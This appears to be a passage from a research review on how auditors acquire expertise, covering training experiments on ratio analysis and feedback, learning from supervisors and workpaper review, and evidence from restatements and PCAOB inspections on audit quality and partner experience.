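| Error | Current assets ÷ current liabilities (expected 2.5) | Cost of sales ÷ inventory (4.4) | Sales ÷ receivables (5.5) | Gross margin (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales overstated | Higher | Same | Lower | Higher |
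| Sales and cost of sales overstated | Higher | Higher | Lower | Same |
| Returned goods not counted in inventory | Lower | Higher | Same | Lower |
| Supplier paid twice | Higher | Same | Same | Same |

Each error leaves a different pattern, and some of the patterns are surprising. For example, paying a supplier twice raises the current ratio, even though it seems like a mistake that should make the company look weaker. If a company has current assets of $250,000 and current liabilities of $100,000, its current ratio is 2.5. A duplicate payment of $10,000 reduces both by the same amount, so the ratio rises to about 2.7 (240 ÷ 90). A trainee who has only memorised the formula could easily expect the ratio to fall.

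Bonner and Walker compared instruction in "how-to rules," which give trainees the steps to take, with instruction in "understanding rules," which give the reasons for those steps. They combined these with different kinds of practice. After a practice problem, a trainee might receive no feedback, the right answer (outcome feedback), or an explanation of why it was right (explanatory feedback). The table shows which combinations produced knowledge.

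| | How-to rules | Understanding rules |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | No | No |
| Practice without feedback | No | No |
| Practice with outcome feedback | No | Yes |
| Practice with explanatory feedback | Yes | Yes |

Practice alone taught trainees nothing, presumably because they could not tell which of their answers were wrong. Outcome feedback helped only those who had first learned the reasons behind the steps. If these trainees hear that the client paid a supplier twice, they can work out why only one ratio changed. Trainees who know only the steps learn that their answer was wrong, but not what to do differently next time.

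This matters to firms because explanations take up experienced auditors' time, and under pressure those auditors may give a wrong explanation or none. Bonner and Walker suggest that teaching the reasons beforehand could adequately replace these explanations. When they wrote, however, universities and firms mostly taught only how-to rules for ratio analysis.

Stuart repeated part of the experiment with 85 accounting students in Singapore, who were used to large lectures without quizzes or marked homework. She randomly assigned them to three rooms. One group got no training, another got an hour of training and practice without feedback, and the third got the same with explanatory feedback. All three then had 30 minutes to answer four questions, two of which required them to pick out what mattered from a client's background information and accounts. The group with feedback did better than the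 other two. But each group had its own room, so differences between the sessions could explain some of the result.

The practice problems were also easier than real ones in some ways. A gross margin of 60% where trainees expected 40% was obvious, and the multiple-choice format always included the right answer. The fixed changes in the ratios were inconsistent with each other. Invented sales large enough to raise the margin from 40% to 60% would reduce sales ÷ receivables from 5.5 to about 2.2, but the problems would show 4.9. Trainees could therefore learn which way an error moves each ratio, but not how far. Auditors need to know the size of the change too, to tell whether one error explains the whole discrepancy or only part of it.

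### Teaching categories before cases

Bonner and Walker's trainees learned to recognise an error from its effects. Bonner and colleagues tested whether instruction can also help people learn how often errors occur. They suspected that new auditors learn little about error frequency from their first audits because they don't yet sort errors by transaction cycle or audit objective.

The experiment had two stages. In the first, 65 undergraduate and MBA students taking accounting courses learned to group nine errors, some by the three cycles and the others by the three objectives. A computer explained why each error belonged in its group, then asked 18 multiple-choice questions and explained the correct answer after each. The students went through the questions up to four times, stopping once they got no more than one wrong. The session took about half an hour.

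The students grouped the errors poorly before the lesson, but all of them did it perfectly afterwards. A day or two later, all but one still could.

In the second stage, the researchers showed the students the nine errors on a screen, as in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, with each category appearing 7, 14 or 28 times. The students then estimated how often they had seen each category, including those that only the other group had learned.

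| Times the category appeared | Average estimate, categories learned beforehand | Average estimate, other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 14 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| 28 | 19.2 | 15.5 |

As the true number rose by 21, students' estimates rose by about 7 for the categories they had learned and by less than 3 for the others. Every student answered both kinds of question, so the difference can't be due to some students being more able or trying harder.

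Even the better estimates rose only a third as fast as the true numbers. To judge whether this was poor, Bonner and colleagues took Butt's data on how well people estimate the frequency of individual errors and summed her participants' estimates by category. These totals rose 30% as fast as the true numbers for her students and 44% as fast for her experienced auditors. The trained students had therefore done about as well as students would if they made no mistakes in grouping errors into categories.

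The researchers then showed the students which errors belonged to each category, including the categories they hadn't learned, and asked for new estimates. This made little difference. The average correlation between a student's ranking of the categories and the true ranking fell from 0.54 to 0.48 for the categories learned beforehand and rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for the others.

Memory may explain why the late help did so little. Students who had learned the objectives could store each showing of "fictitious investments" as another validity error, while those who had learned the cycles would store it as another investment error. To estimate the number of validity errors, the second group would have to remember how often they had seen each of three errors and add up the numbers. With a list of the three errors, they would know what to add, but they still wouldn't have kept a count of each one.

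A simpler explanation is that the students may have stuck to their first answers, having answered the same questions earlier in the session. Bonner and colleagues think this unlikely because the students did other tasks in between. They could have tested it by giving some students the list before they had made any estimates.

If this research is right, auditors don't get the full benefit of their early experience. New auditors learn the categories gradually, partly because standards and textbooks define audit objectives inconsistently. By the time they can sort errors into these categories, they may no longer be able to count the ones they saw in their first year.

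The students also planned an audit by dividing 100 hours among the categories. When they had already estimated the frequencies, they gave 28, 30 and 41 hours to the learned categories that had appeared 7, 14 and 28 times. When they planned the audit first, they gave the same categories 36, 28 and 35 hours. They may not have realised that the frequencies mattered until they were asked to estimate them. Trainers may therefore have to prompt novices to use what they know.

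Lessons on cycles worked as well as lessons on objectives, which gives some support to the suggestion by Nelson and colleagues that firms train auditors to group errors by cycle as readily as by objective. But the students learned only nine errors and needed to remember the groups for at most two days. The errors also came ten seconds apart, each described in one sentence, whereas an auditor may go weeks between errors and come across each one in a file full of other details.

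### Explaining the answer to oneself

In the ratio problems, a trainer could explain exactly how an error had produced the figures. Auditors also have to judge estimates, which don't follow from the books in the same way. Earley (2001), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing*, studied how to train novice auditors to judge property valuations. One figure they have to assess is the discount rate, which converts a property's future income into a value today. A building that will earn $1 million a year indefinitely is worth $10 million at a rate of 10% and $12.5 million at 8%, so a client can raise the valuation by a quarter by lowering the rate two percentage points.

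Whether a rate is reasonable depends on how several facts combine. For example, having only one tenant might be safe if the tenant is a government department with a 20-year lease, but risky if it is a new shop whose lease ends next year.

Earley tested two inexpensive ways of teaching these relationships: explanatory feedback and self-explanation, in which trainees explain the reasoning behind a judgment themselves. Each improved procedural knowledge, and the two together worked better than either alone. Self-explanation helped mainly when trainees reasoned well.

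A second experiment by Earley, *A Note on The Use of Self-explanation as a Training Tool* (2003), varied whether auditors learned the right answer before or after explaining. Those who explained without knowing the answer reasoned less well and then performed worse. A trainee who has wrongly accepted an 8% rate will probably try to justify it and may learn that justification, whereas one who already knows the rate was too low has to work out why it was too low.

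Outcome feedback looks more useful here than in Bonner and Walker's experiment, where it helped only after the right instruction. In both studies, trainees seem to have benefited from being given the right answer when they could work out why it was right. But Earley couldn't assign people to reason well or badly, so some of the link between reasoning and performance may reflect ability. This kind of feedback is also unavailable on a real audit, where nobody can tell the trainee what the right discount rate was.

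### Studying someone else's solution

Novices often learn from worked examples, such as last year's workpapers or a completed spreadsheet. Wynder and Luckett (1999), in *The effects of understanding rules and a worked example*, compared a worked example with understanding rules. Both improved performance, but only the understanding rules increased procedural knowledge. The example gave people shortcuts for that task. In the ratio problems, a trainee might learn that a higher margin and slower-paying customers mean false sales, and could then get similar problems right without being able to diagnose an unfamiliar error. People who received both the rules and an example performed best, even with little practice and no feedback.

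Dillard-Eggers and Roberts (2010), in *An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge*, found instead that studying worked examples could improve people's procedural knowledge for explaining unexpected ratios. The effect depended on what facts people already knew, which may help explain the different conclusions. Trainees who don't understand the accounts involved may only be able to copy the steps of a solution, without seeing why each follows from the last.

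The 2010 result also qualifies Bonner and Walker's finding that trainees learn nothing from instruction without practice. An example that shows the reasoning gives trainees much of what explanatory feedback would, without taking up a senior auditor's time. Such examples are therefore attractive to firms, but the conflict with the earlier study gives firms reason to test whether a set of examples helps trainees find unfamiliar errors before relying on it.

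Trainers could also skip the instruction and start with practice. *Conditions for Effective Learning Without Upfront Instruction* (2025) reports two experiments with 597 people, though not in auditing. Participants heard a lecture, practised with feedback that gave only the correct answers, or practised with feedback that also included explanations. In the first experiment, both practice groups scored about 65% on a memory test, and the lecture group scored 46%. But when people had to apply what they had learned more generally, the lecture group scored 39%, the group given explanations 33%, and the group given only correct answers 27%. Auditors rarely see the same case twice, so the second test is closer to what they need.

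### Clues that must be read together

Researchers use the term configural processing when an auditor considers the joint effect of clues that mean little on their own. Suppose a client numbers its invoices in advance and a clerk checks the sequence for gaps. Together, these controls might catch 80% of missing invoices. Either one alone would catch almost none, because the clerk can't find gaps without numbers, and the numbers don't help if nobody checks them. An auditor who assumed that each control caught 40% would badly overrate a client that had only one.

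Leung and Trotman studied which kinds of feedback encourage it. After Leung and Trotman (2005), in *The effects of feedback type on auditor judgment performance*, had looked at tasks that require configural processing and tasks that don't, Leung and Trotman (2008), in *Effect of different types of feedback*, compared four kinds of feedback:

- Outcome feedback tells auditors the right answer.
- Task properties feedback tells them how the clues relate to the right answer.
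- Cognitive feedback tells them how they have been using the clues themselves.
- Combined feedback gives them both task properties and cognitive feedback.

All of these except outcome feedback increased configural processing. Outcome feedback probably failed because a single answer fits too many explanations. A case with five facts has ten pairs of facts that might matter together. An auditor who hears only that the risk was high can't tell whether one fact or some pair of them made it high.

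Cognitive feedback worked by itself, which is more surprising because it describes only the auditor's own habits. But people often can't state the weights they give to different facts, as Bonner noted in her 1990 study of risk assessment. An auditor who sees that they have been treating two controls as separate may realise at once that this makes no sense. They would already need to know how the controls work, so the same feedback might help a beginner less.

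Leung and Trotman's 2008 result is about how far auditors considered clues together. It doesn't show how often they were right, because an auditor can combine clues in the wrong way.

### Training people to think of causes

On a real audit, auditors have to think of possible errors themselves. *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* tested a way of teaching less senior auditors to do this. They learned to produce as many explanations as they could for an unusual figure (divergent thinking), then evaluate the explanations and eliminate any that weren't feasible (convergent thinking).

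Auditors who learned only the first step produced more and better explanations than a control group. Those who learned both steps improved further, and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it. It is odd that learning to eliminate explanations helped them produce more. Auditors may suggest causes more freely when they know they will check them later, or rejecting a weak explanation may make them look for another.

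Training in formal logic had more mixed results in *Teaching logic to auditing students* (2003). Students who received the training were better than experienced auditors at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. An example of an invalid argument is that invented sales would make receivables high, receivables are high, and therefore the client must have invented sales. The conclusion doesn't follow because customers who pay late would also make receivables high.

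The experienced auditors, however, were better at judging whether the premises were believable. If a finance director says that customers in the bicycle trade always pay late in winter, an auditor can't use logic to decide whether to believe it. A short course may improve how auditors reason from what they are told, but they seem to need experience to judge whether it is likely to be true.

### Practising diagnosis without keeping books

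In the ratio experiments, trainees learned to diagnose errors in figures that the researchers supplied. The training didn't include bookkeeping, yet Stuart's students improved after an hour of practice with explanations. People in Dillard-Eggers and Roberts's study even learned from solutions that somebody else had written.

The participants in these experiments already knew some accounting. Stuart's students were second-year accounting majors, and Bonner and colleagues chose students who knew enough accounting to understand the errors but hadn't learned the audit categories. The experiments therefore suggest that people who have learned bookkeeping in a classroom can get better at diagnosis by practising it.

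They don't show that this is the best use of the time. Stuart could have had a fourth group spend the hour recording false sales and duplicate payments in a set of books and watching the ratios change. That group might have understood better why each ratio changed.

In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) compared accounting students who first prepared audit tests with others who first reviewed them. Both groups had practice, but those who had prepared tests were better at finding mechanical errors in a later review. Preparing the tests may have shown them where a calculation or a cross-reference tends to go wrong. Carrasco also planted conceptual errors, which are harder to learn to find this way because a person can carry out every step of a test without learning whether it was the right test to do.

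## Learning at work from supervisors and from reviewing workpapers

Auditors spend much more time on engagements than in training, so they must learn most of their trade from the work and from the people who supervise it. Davis and Solomon doubted that learning on the job was enough to make auditors experts, so they objected to measuring skill by years of service.

### The case against years of service

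In John Anderson's theory of skill acquisition, practice makes people quicker at a task and lets beginners correct their early misunderstandings of it. But they can correct these only if something reveals them. For example, auditors who use ratios to judge which companies might go bankrupt, and never learn which ones did, may sort companies into groups that look sensible but are all equally likely to fail.

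Auditors seldom get outcome feedback on the judgments that researchers have usually studied, such as those about inherent risk and materiality. Davis and Solomon listed the feedback that auditors do receive:

| Source | Timing | What it comments on |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's own tests | During the audit | Outcome: the evidence that the tests produce |
| Review within the team | During the audit | Whether the work meets the firm's and the profession's standards |
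| Review by a partner from outside the team | Near the end of the audit | Whether the work meets those standards |
| In-house inspections and reviews by other firms | Within one to two years | Whether the work meets those standards |
| Lawsuits | More than two years later | Outcome: an alleged audit failure or a judge's opinion |

Lawsuits are rare and come late, so auditors learn about outcomes mainly from their own tests. Others who comment on their work want to know whether the team followed the standards and could defend its decisions. Suppose a senior concludes that the bicycle wholesaler's allowance for bad debts is reasonable. The memo cites the right standard and evidence and passes every review, but the wholesaler's customers later default on twice the allowance. The senior, who may be on another audit by then, has learned how to write a memo that passes review.

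Davis and Solomon also considered whether competition could make up for the missing feedback by forcing out everyone with poor judgment, so that the auditors left after ten years would be good. They accepted that firms probably do get rid of the worst. But firms also promote people for working efficiently or bringing in clients, so a long career doesn't prove good technical judgment.

Davis and Solomon concluded that years of service are a poor measure of expertise in technical judgments, which could explain many of the inconsistent results in studies of experience. They thought years of service were a better measure of skills such as winning clients, where auditors soon find out whether they have succeeded. The benefits of experience can also fade. A partner may be no better than a senior at documenting a client's controls, and possibly worse after years of leaving that job to others. Davis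 and Solomon wanted researchers to record how recently auditors had done a task and how many hours they had spent on it.

### How experience can teach the wrong lesson

Auditors learn outcomes mainly from test results, but those results depend on what they chose to test. In *The Auditor and Learning from Experience* (1984), which they presented as a set of conjectures, Waller and Felix questioned how well auditors learn from experience. Davis and Solomon point to a problem that psychologists call "outcome irrelevant learning structures", in which people see much the same outcomes whether or not their judgment was good.

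The self-fulfilling prophecy that Caster and colleagues described is a trap of this kind. Suppose an auditor rates controls as strong at 100 clients and weak at another 100. The ratings are worthless, so misstatements are equally common in both groups. But the auditor tests lightly where controls seem strong and heavily where they seem weak.

| | Controls rated strong | Controls rated weak |
|---|---|---|
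| Clients | 100 | 100 |
| Clients with a material misstatement | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the tests find it | 25% | 80% |
| Misstatements found | 5 | 16 |

An auditor who finds three times as many misstatements where controls were rated weak will naturally conclude that the ratings work. Another ten years of similar results would only make the auditor more confident. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace's finding that auditors discovered more errors where they rated controls as weak could partly have arisen in this way.

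Even an auditor who finds an error at a client whose controls they rated as strong may not learn from it. Davis and Solomon suggest that many auditors wouldn't connect the error with that rating, which they gave weeks earlier. They also cite evidence that doctors become more overconfident as they gain experience.

### Outcomes that auditors do see

Davis and Solomon's own list contains the main reply to their argument. An auditor who suspects that the wholesaler left out a purchase can look through the bills that arrived in January and may find the missing one by the afternoon. Because this feedback is quick and clear, auditors should be able to learn more from experience about what causes an unusual margin than about where to set materiality.

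This feedback can teach auditors to raise fewer false alarms, but it gives them little help in learning what they overlook. Auditors who suspect an error and check will usually find out whether they were right, but when they don't suspect an error, they don't check and so never hear about it.

Some auditors are clearly very good. Davis and Solomon acknowledged that firms commonly name technical experts whom everyone else consults, and asked how these people could become experts without outcome feedback. A firm's choice isn't strong evidence of skill, because the firm may pick the people whose answers are easiest to defend. The few partners who consistently found the frauds in Johnson's four cases are better evidence, because the researchers knew the right answers.

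This may be partly because auditors can learn from other kinds of feedback. In Leung and Trotman's experiment, auditors got better at considering clues together when they heard how the clues were related, or how they had been using the clues. A supervisor with time can explain both without knowing how the case turned out.

### What supervisors teach

Westermann, Bedard and Earley (2015), in *Learning the “Craft” of Auditing*, interviewed partners about how auditors learn the technical side of their work on client engagements, and how social, economic and regulatory changes have affected this. The partners credited their own technical knowledge to experience on engagements, and thought that new auditors still learn in much the same way. But the study interviewed only people for whom this way of learning worked, and auditors who learned little from their supervisors have probably left.

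Junior auditors seem to need their managers' time and support. *Supportive management culture helps the informal learning of young auditors* (2020) reports a survey of 95 New England auditors, recruited through LinkedIn, which found that both mattered for informal learning. The survey recorded what auditors think helps them and did not measure how much they learned.

Supervisors spend little time coaching. *Coaching Today's Auditors* (Andiola, Brazel, Downey and colleagues) cites estimates that supervisors spend up to 30% of their time on review and about a fifth of that on coaching. This comes to about 6% at most, or less than three hours in a 45-hour week. The paper also cites evidence that staff auditors tend not to see coaching as a main purpose of review.

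Deadlines make reviewers less careful too. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, looked for mistakes such as wrong dates, misspellings and missing required wording in the audit reports for 1,875 company-years. Mistakes were more common when the auditors finished close to the filing deadline. Several people are supposed to read a report before it goes out, so even a misspelling that does little harm may be a sign of careless review.

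What staff auditors learn also depends on who reviews them. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, found strong evidence that auditors tailor their work to their reviewer's preferences, though they were less aware that their own staff did the same for them. This fits Davis and Solomon's argument, because a staff auditor can see at once whether the reviewer is satisfied but may never find out whether the conclusion was right.

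### Who gets coached

Andiola and colleagues tested what makes reviewers teach. They asked 132 audit seniors, who averaged 33 months' experience, to review a staff auditor's search for unrecorded liabilities (bills the client owes but hasn't recorded). All the seniors reviewed the same workpaper, which contained three planted errors. The researchers varied whether the preparer worked in the senior's own office or abroad, and whether the preparer was likely to return to the same client next year.

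Two former audit managers then rated, from 1 to 10, how much each senior's comments would help the preparer develop. No senior scored 8 or more. One low-rated reviewer told the preparer to check documents more carefully because there were at least three mistakes, and to report back after redoing the work. A high-rated reviewer gave the preparer a question to ask in every later search. This reviewer noticed that some goods had arrived on 2 January and asked about the delivery terms, because the client might already have owed for them on 31 December.

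Seniors felt closer to preparers from their own office (3.4 against 2.1 on a seven-point scale). They also expected to benefit more from coaching someone who was likely to return (6.8 against 5.9 out of 10). Seniors who felt closer to the preparer or expected more benefit were more eager to help and wrote more instructive comments. This is discouraging for firms with high turnover. Andiola and colleagues cite a finding that about half the hours on an engagement come from people who weren't on it the year before.

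Seniors who coached more also found more of the seeded errors, though they took longer. Explaining a mistake to someone may make a reviewer read more carefully. However, the researchers didn't assign seniors to coach, and conscientious seniors may be better at both coaching and finding errors. More experienced seniors coached no better than the others, perhaps because reviewers rarely find out whether anyone learned from their comments.

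### Supervision at a distance

Staff auditors increasingly work apart from their supervisors. According to Carrasco, audit managers do most of their reviews electronically rather than face to face. She describes an experiment by Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) in which seniors assessed whether a client could stay in business. Those who expected to discuss their work in person made better judgments but took longer.

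Firms have also moved basic tasks to service centres, often abroad. Carrasco cites estimates that these centres did about 5% of the hours on US audits in 2011, and that large firms expected the share to reach 8% to 10%. Staff auditors used to learn on this work, which includes sending confirmations, checking arithmetic and testing the prices of investments. An official at the PCAOB complained that new auditors were no longer getting experience of "the basic fundamentals of auditing".

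Sharing a task with a service centre may also cause problems. Carrasco reports a study by Downey (2013) in which novice auditors performed worse when they completed only part of a task than when they completed all of it. An auditor who receives a half-finished test may have little idea why the first half was done that way.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Researchers who study workpaper review usually distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out or recording a test, such as reversing the debit and credit in a proposed adjustment. A conceptual error is a mistake about what the test needs to show. In one of Carrasco's examples, a staff auditor signs off on the year-end valuation of an investment after checking only what the client paid for it.

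Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, divide preparers' errors another way, into wrong decisions about items in the sample and wrong conclusions about the whole population. A reviewer can often spot a wrong conclusion by reading the workpaper, but may have to go back to the documents to find a wrong decision about an item, such as one based on a misread invoice.

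Ramsay (1994) found in an experiment that seniors were better at detecting mechanical errors and managers were better at detecting conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down. Staff auditors were more accurate than seniors on the mechanical errors in a set of invented workpapers, while seniors were more accurate on the conceptual errors. The combined results of a staff auditor and a senior were better than those of two seniors or two staff auditors.

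A senior and a staff auditor can catch more errors together than two seniors if each is better at finding a different kind. Suppose a senior catches 60% of conceptual errors and 30% of mechanical ones, a staff auditor catches 30% and 60%, and each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's. Two seniors would catch 84% of the conceptual errors but only 51% of the mechanical ones, an average of about 68%. A senior and a staff auditor would catch 72% of both.

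In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested the professional literature's advice that each rank should look only for the errors it is good at finding. They report in *Workpaper Reviews*, their summary for practitioners, that 35 managers and 39 seniors took part and that the specialised reviews were slower and less accurate. One possible reason is that reviewers have to understand the whole workpaper whether or not they specialise. A figure that doesn't add up may also be the first sign that the preparer misunderstood the test.

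Managers' advantage with conceptual errors depends on knowing the industry. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) had seniors and managers review work individually, then combined their results as if they had worked in teams. Seniors again added mechanical errors to the team's findings and managers added conceptual ones, but only when the auditors were reviewing work from their own industry. A manager from another industry has just as many years of audit work, so those years alone can't be enough to produce the advantage.

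Reviewers overestimate their own accuracy. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found staff auditors and seniors equally overconfident about errors in workpapers. In the coaching experiment, seniors with more experience of auditing and reviewing in general found more of the seeded errors, but those who had reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities before found fewer, perhaps because they were overconfident. The three measures of experience overlapped a good deal, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

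### Whether reviewers must have done the work first

Almost everyone who reviews audit work has done it first, so studies that compare ranks include hardly any reviewers who never prepared a workpaper. In the coaching experiment, 96% of the seniors had already prepared or reviewed the same kind of test. These studies show how firms produce reviewers, but they can't show whether people could learn to review without preparing workpapers first.

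Carrasco makes a theoretical case that auditors must prepare workpapers before reviewing them, based on a well-known classification of thinking skills in which people must learn to apply a procedure before they can evaluate how others have applied it. That is plausible, but trainees can also practise a procedure in a classroom, so it doesn't require years of preparing workpapers for clients.

Carrasco's own experiment is the most direct test of the theory, and it gives less support than her summary suggests. She studied 67 master's students who averaged about seven weeks of audit experience. For about 23 minutes, half of them prepared a set of tests on investments while the other half reviewed a completed set without errors. Then they all reviewed another client's workpapers, which contained five mechanical and three conceptual errors. Some worked alone, and others worked with someone in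 the room playing an audit manager, knowing that this person would not review their work.

| Average errors found | Prepared first | Reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, working alone | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Mechanical, manager in the room | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Conceptual, working alone | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Conceptual, manager in the room | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Preparing tests helped only with finding mechanical errors, and only when the manager was present. Those who had prepared tests and then worked alone did slightly worse than those who had only reviewed. Across all eight errors, the number found did not differ significantly between the two kinds of practice (1.06 against 0.94).

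The one clear gain comes from a group of 14 students. Those who prepared tests had also started with slightly higher scores on a quiz about investments. When Carrasco allowed for this, preparing still had an overall effect on mechanical errors, but the one-tailed p-value was 0.044, or about 0.09 two-tailed. The task was also so hard that most students missed about seven of the eight errors, which makes a benefit from either kind of practice hard to detect. The students who prepared tests also did so for only 23 minutes, which is much less practice than two years of preparing them.

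The differences between ranks are harder to interpret. Managers are worse at finding slips than seniors, who are worse than staff. This is surprising if people learn to find slips by preparing workpapers, because managers have all prepared plenty. Recent practice may matter more than total practice, as Davis and Solomon's remarks on forgetting would suggest. Or managers may still be able to find slips but look for other things when they review. Harding and Trotman favour something like the second explanation, and describe auditors reviewing more conceptually as they rise in rank.

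Reviewers who prepared workpapers longest ago are the best at finding conceptual errors. Their advantage could come from having since planned audits, reviewed a great deal of work or come to know an industry, or from firms promoting the most able people. These results don't suggest that managers would lack the skill if they had spent less time as juniors, but no study has tested this.

Some seniors have little or no experience as staff auditors, because audit firms hire accountants from business and may start them as seniors or second-year staff. Andiola and colleagues suspect this partly explains why the less experienced seniors in their sample found fewer errors, since some may never have performed the test they were reviewing. The researchers didn't directly compare these hires with seniors promoted from staff. Such a comparison would also have reflected the years many of the hires had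 spent preparing the kind of accounts that auditors check.

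## Records of audit outcomes and the experience of the auditor

Much of the evidence on experience comes from auditors working on invented cases. Researchers can also check whether experienced auditors miss fewer misstatements in real audits. But nobody keeps a list of missed misstatements, so researchers have to infer them from public data.

### How researchers infer missed misstatements

The clearest sign is a restatement. If a listed company announces that the profit it published two years ago was materially too high, its auditor gave the wrong opinion on those accounts. As Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang point out in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (2018), however, a restatement happens only if a misstatement occurs and somebody detects it. Counting the auditor's own part separately gives three factors:

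restatement rate = share of companies with a material misstatement before the audit × share of these that the auditor misses × share of the misses that someone later discovers

A restatement rate of 3% could mean that 10% of companies had a misstatement, auditors missed 60% of them, and half of the missed misstatements were later discovered (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50). It could also mean that 30% of companies had one, auditors missed only 12.5% of them, and 80% of those were later discovered (0.30 × 0.125 × 0.80). The restatement rate is the same in both cases, although auditors caught 40% of misstatements in the first and 87.5% in the second.

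Regulators' inspections provide a second measure. PCAOB inspectors review some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky. They report a "Part I.A" deficiency if the auditors gave their opinion without enough evidence to support it. These findings measure the quality of the audit work, whether or not the accounts were right.

The third measure is unusual accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash, such as unpaid invoices. Researchers estimate what accruals would be normal for a company and treat the rest as a possible sign of manipulation. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler reports a profit of $2 million but took in only $1.2 million in cash, a gap of $800,000, and a statistical model predicts a gap of $500,000. The extra $300,000 might come from invented sales, or from a new customer that takes 90 days to pay. Singer and Zhang cite research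 that found abnormal accruals to be a noisy measure of the quality of profits and an even noisier measure of the quality of audits.

### Few restatements, many deficient audits

The PCAOB staff note *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that serious restatements ran at about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. In these "Big R" restatements, a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts.

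In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues counted misstated years instead of restatement announcements, since one announcement can cover several years. Companies later made serious restatements of about 8.5% of annual accounts for 2005, less than 5% for 2007, and only 1–2% for the most recent years studied, which end in 2022. Some recent misstatements may not have come to light yet, but the researchers collected their data in March 2025, and the misstatements that companies corrected had lasted about a year and a half on average.

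Inspection results look much worse. The table's figures for all firms come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), those for small firms from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and those for the six largest firms from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

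| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% | – |

The rate for all firms had been lower, at 29% in 2020 and 34% in 2021, according to CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025). Internationally, regulators' three-year average has risen from 30% to 33%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

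How can so many audits be deficient when so few companies restate? Doxey and colleagues answer that most audits reach the right opinion, and that this is what an audit is for. Between 2004 and 2021, PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits, but the inspections led to only 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, counts one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. An auditor who counts too few bicycles has done deficient work, but the stock figure may still be right. Doxey and colleagues also interviewed 20 members of companies' audit committees, the directors who oversee the auditor, and 19 of them thought that audit quality was high. (One of the researchers holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young.)

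The less flattering reading is that auditors owe much of their accuracy to the people who prepare the accounts. Doxey and colleagues consider an auditor who does no work and approves everything. Like an auditor who never suspects fraud, this one will usually be right, because most accounts are accurate. They argue that people object to such an auditor because the luck would eventually run out, so the objection is about accuracy over time. That is a fair defence of their definition of audit quality, but a high rate of correct opinions doesn't show that auditors are good at finding misstatements unless we know how many there were to find.

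Restatements also don't reveal misstatements that nobody has discovered. Doxey and colleagues describe several attempts to estimate how common these are. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the unusual scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the audit firm collapsed in 2002 to estimate that 41% of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives of large US companies, and none admitted to fraud in the financial statements when asked directly. The researchers also asked indirectly, by mixing fraud into a list of harmless statements so that no individual had to confess, and estimated that 12.4% of companies had committed fraud in the past five years. The 90% confidence interval was very wide, from 1.2% to 23.6%.

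Doxey and colleagues doubt that so much could stay hidden from auditors, short sellers, journalists and regulators for long. They point out that even risk-based inspections rarely lead to restatements. But an inspector can see that the auditors didn't test a figure and still not know what the test would have found.

The sharp fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate may not reflect better audits alone. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own fall from 28% to 5%. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14–17% for 2025, not 8%. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, so the regulator may have become more lenient. The post describes this as speculation because the inspection process is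 confidential. Still, a weakness of deficiency rates is that they can change because the inspectors have changed.

### Partners and their teams

To link outcomes to experience, researchers need to know who did each audit. Taiwanese audit reports name the partners in charge, which is why much of the research uses Taiwanese data.

Chi, Lisic and colleagues (2018), in *Information in Financial Statement Misstatements at the Engagement Partner Level*, asked whether an audit partner with a misstatement at one client tends to have them at others. They studied 13,505 annual accounts from 1996 to 2010, leaving out companies that had misstated their accounts in the previous three years so that a few careless companies couldn't produce the result. A company was 13% more likely to misstate its accounts if another of its partner's clients had done so the year before. Only about 1% of companies misstated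 their accounts in a given year, so if the 13% is a relative increase, it amounts to about one extra misstatement in 750 audits.

The link was weaker for partners with more than the average 12 years of general audit experience. Experience in the client's industry also seemed to weaken it. When the researchers tested all the factors together, industry experience no longer seemed to matter, and the result for general experience was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Years with the particular client made no difference.

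Chi, Lisic and colleagues also found that partners whose clients had restated their financial statements were more likely to disappear from the data within five years. Partners with long experience are therefore partly the ones who remained after the kind of selection Davis and Solomon described. Partners may also learn from their mistakes, but those who left might never have improved, however long they stayed.

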